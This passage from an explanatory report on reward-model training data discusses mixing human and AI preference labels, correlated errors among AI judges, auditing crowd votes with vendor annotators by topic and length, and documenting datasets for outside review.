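| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting human labels worked clearly better than assigning the same number at random on Anthropic's data, and slightly better on TL;DR. But the result does not show that a few human labels are better than a full set. The final reward model relabeled the whole dataset for the targeted version, which probably removed a lot of noise, while the all-human version kept its original labels. Xu and colleagues also cite the cleaner data as a reason for the result. An all-human dataset cleaned in the same way might have done better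 than the targeted one.

When the team ran five rounds on Anthropic's data without human labels, the reward model's accuracy stayed at about 75%, versus 87.7% with them. Accuracy also stayed near 75% when the team used human labels but neither repeated them nor left out the doubtful AI labels.

These accuracy figures are surprisingly high. The best setting reached 89.6%, while Meta's helpfulness model matched only 72% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels. The labels in this test were probably much more consistent than ordinary crowd labels. They also came from existing datasets, so no annotator had to judge a batch of almost entirely difficult pairs, which could tire annotators and cause more mistakes.

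### Deciding whose labels to buy

An AI may predict some people's preferences much better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, take this into account when they choose which comparisons to send to people. A small model predicts each person's choice, and three stronger models estimate how wrong the prediction is likely to be:

expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

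Here p is the small model's probability that the person prefers answer A, and μ is the stronger models' average. If both are 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If the small model gives 0.9 and the stronger ones average 0.3, the expected error is 0.57, so a human label is more useful for that comparison. The method also prioritizes people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly, and any group the developer considers especially important.

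With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between using only AI labels and using only true ones. Choosing the comparisons that the small model was least sure about recovered 40% to 49%. However, the new method beat the best older one by only 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points on the underlying score. The study also used synthetic profiles instead of real people, and its "human" labels were already in the dataset.

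Giving one group priority can leave less for others. In one setting, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen 10% of the profiles gave those profiles more than a third of the labels, and the average quality of everyone's labels fell.

Practical limits, such as how many tasks each crowd worker can take, also affect how tasks are assigned. *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling* (Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba, 2026) estimates how accurate each worker or AI would be on a task, then assigns the tasks within those limits.

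### When the AI is confidently wrong

All these methods can miss a mistake that several models share. If every model in Ding and colleagues' formula favors the longer answer, the expected error looks low, so no person reviews the pair.

Agreement between AI judges is only limited evidence that people would choose the same label. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, found that labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when three AI judges agreed and 57.9% when they split. The human consensus still differed from more than a fifth of the unanimous labels, and the difference between the two groups could be chance because each had at most 50 pairs.

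*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that when judges make related errors, a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes. A standard approximation is

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, 32 judges are worth about two.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study what to do after judges have approved a label. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and judges approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. Two independent approvals raise the chance to about 95%. But if the answer labeled better is long and the judges also like long answers, they might approve the label 90% of the time even when it is wrong. The chance then stays at 70% after both approvals.

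Their method accounts for both explanations and can request a fresh label or a final ruling instead of another approval. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it modestly reduced the combined cost of checks and mistakes, by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately.

A simpler safeguard is to have people judge some of the easy cases too. *CropReward* (2026), a dataset of cropped photographs, uses five AI votes only to decide how many people judge each pair: two if the votes are unanimous, and four or six if they are split. People provide every final label and do not see the AI votes. Hiding the votes is sensible because annotators tend to defer to an AI's suggestion when they see it, as *Double Triangle Annotation* notes.

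### Auditing crowd votes with vendor labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 crowd votes, each for one of two answers (all figures here are invented). It draws 1,000 votes at random and has three vendor annotators judge each pair without seeing the vote. The majority of the three matches the vote on 680 pairs, or 68%. The standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the agreement rate for all 100,000 votes is probably between 65% and 71%.

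A 68% match between the vendor majority and the votes does not show which side is right. If their errors are independent, the vendor majority could be right 95% of the time and the votes 70%, or the reverse, or both could be right 80% of the time. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) has the same ambiguity in real data. It had an AI judge relabel 155,577 Arena comparisons, and the judge matched 68.12% of the votes. The paper calls this the judge's accuracy, but the figure would be the same if the judge had been right every time it disagreed with a vote.

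The developer can learn more by dividing the sample by topic and answer length. Before it sees the results, it sets a rule for each group:

- If the vendor majority matches at least 75% of votes, keep the votes.
- If the match is lower and the three annotators are unanimous on fewer than half the pairs, give the votes half weight.
- If the match is lower but the annotators are usually unanimous, have specialists check the mismatched pairs without seeing either label. Relabel the group if they side with the vendor at least two thirds of the time. Otherwise, give the votes half weight.

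| Group | Pairs audited | Vendor majority matched vote | All three annotators agreed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, similar lengths | 100 | 79% | 72% | Keep |
| Code, one answer much longer | 100 | 77% | 70% | Keep |
| Facts, similar lengths | 200 | 76% | 70% | Keep |
| Facts, one answer much longer | 200 | 56% | 68% | Check, then relabel |
| Creative writing, similar lengths | 200 | 65% | 41% | Half weight |
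| Creative writing, one answer much longer | 200 | 65% | 40% | Half weight |

The creative writing votes may contain no mistakes. If 73% of visitors and 73% of annotators preferred the same answer in each pair, the vendor majority would match a single visitor's vote about 65% of the time, and all three annotators would agree on about 41% of pairs. Relabeling would mostly replace the visitors' tastes with the annotators'. The rule reduces the weight of a single vote on such a pair because one vote is weak evidence of what most visitors prefer. But this also cuts creative writing from 40% of the training mix to 25%, so the developer may need to collect more of it.

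On factual questions with one much longer answer, by contrast, the annotators usually agree with each other but not with the visitors. Suppose the visitor chose the longer answer in most of the 88 mismatches. The visitors may have been impressed by length, or the annotators may have followed an instruction to penalize length and overlooked a useful detail. If the specialists check the claims and agree with the vendor's label on 66 of the 88 pairs, the developer should relabel the group under the rule, which means relabeling about 20,000 pairs instead of all 100,000.

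The developer should relabel the whole group, including pairs in which the visitor chose the shorter answer. If it relabeled only the votes for longer answers, mistaken votes for shorter ones would remain and bias the data towards short answers.

The other factual group passes at 76%, but its standard error is 3 points, so it might have failed with a different sample. Auditing more pairs from groups near the threshold would make the decision more reliable.

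Rare topics also need a larger sample. If 1% of the votes concern medicine, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten medical votes. The developer can audit an extra hundred and give each medical vote less weight in the overall figure. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a related approach that concentrates human labels on the items that contribute most to an estimate's uncertainty.

### Records for outsiders

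Someone who receives only the finished dataset cannot repeat this audit or tell whether the choices behind it were reasonable. The developer should therefore publish:

- the source of each prompt, and any filtering or rewriting before annotators saw it
- the full instructions, with the date of each change
- how it recruited, screened and paid the annotators, with an anonymous code for each person so that outsiders can look for individual habits
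- every label before filtering, marked as vendor, crowd or AI, with the model's name and version for AI labels
- whether annotators saw an AI label before choosing, and the rule that decided which pairs went to people
- the number of pairs excluded at each step, by topic and language, with the reasons
- the dates of the prompts, answers and labels

Unfiltered labels are especially important in a mixed dataset because filtering can inflate agreement. Before signing with a vendor, the developer should negotiate the right to publish individual labels, or at least the instructions, the exclusion counts and the agreement rates before filtering.
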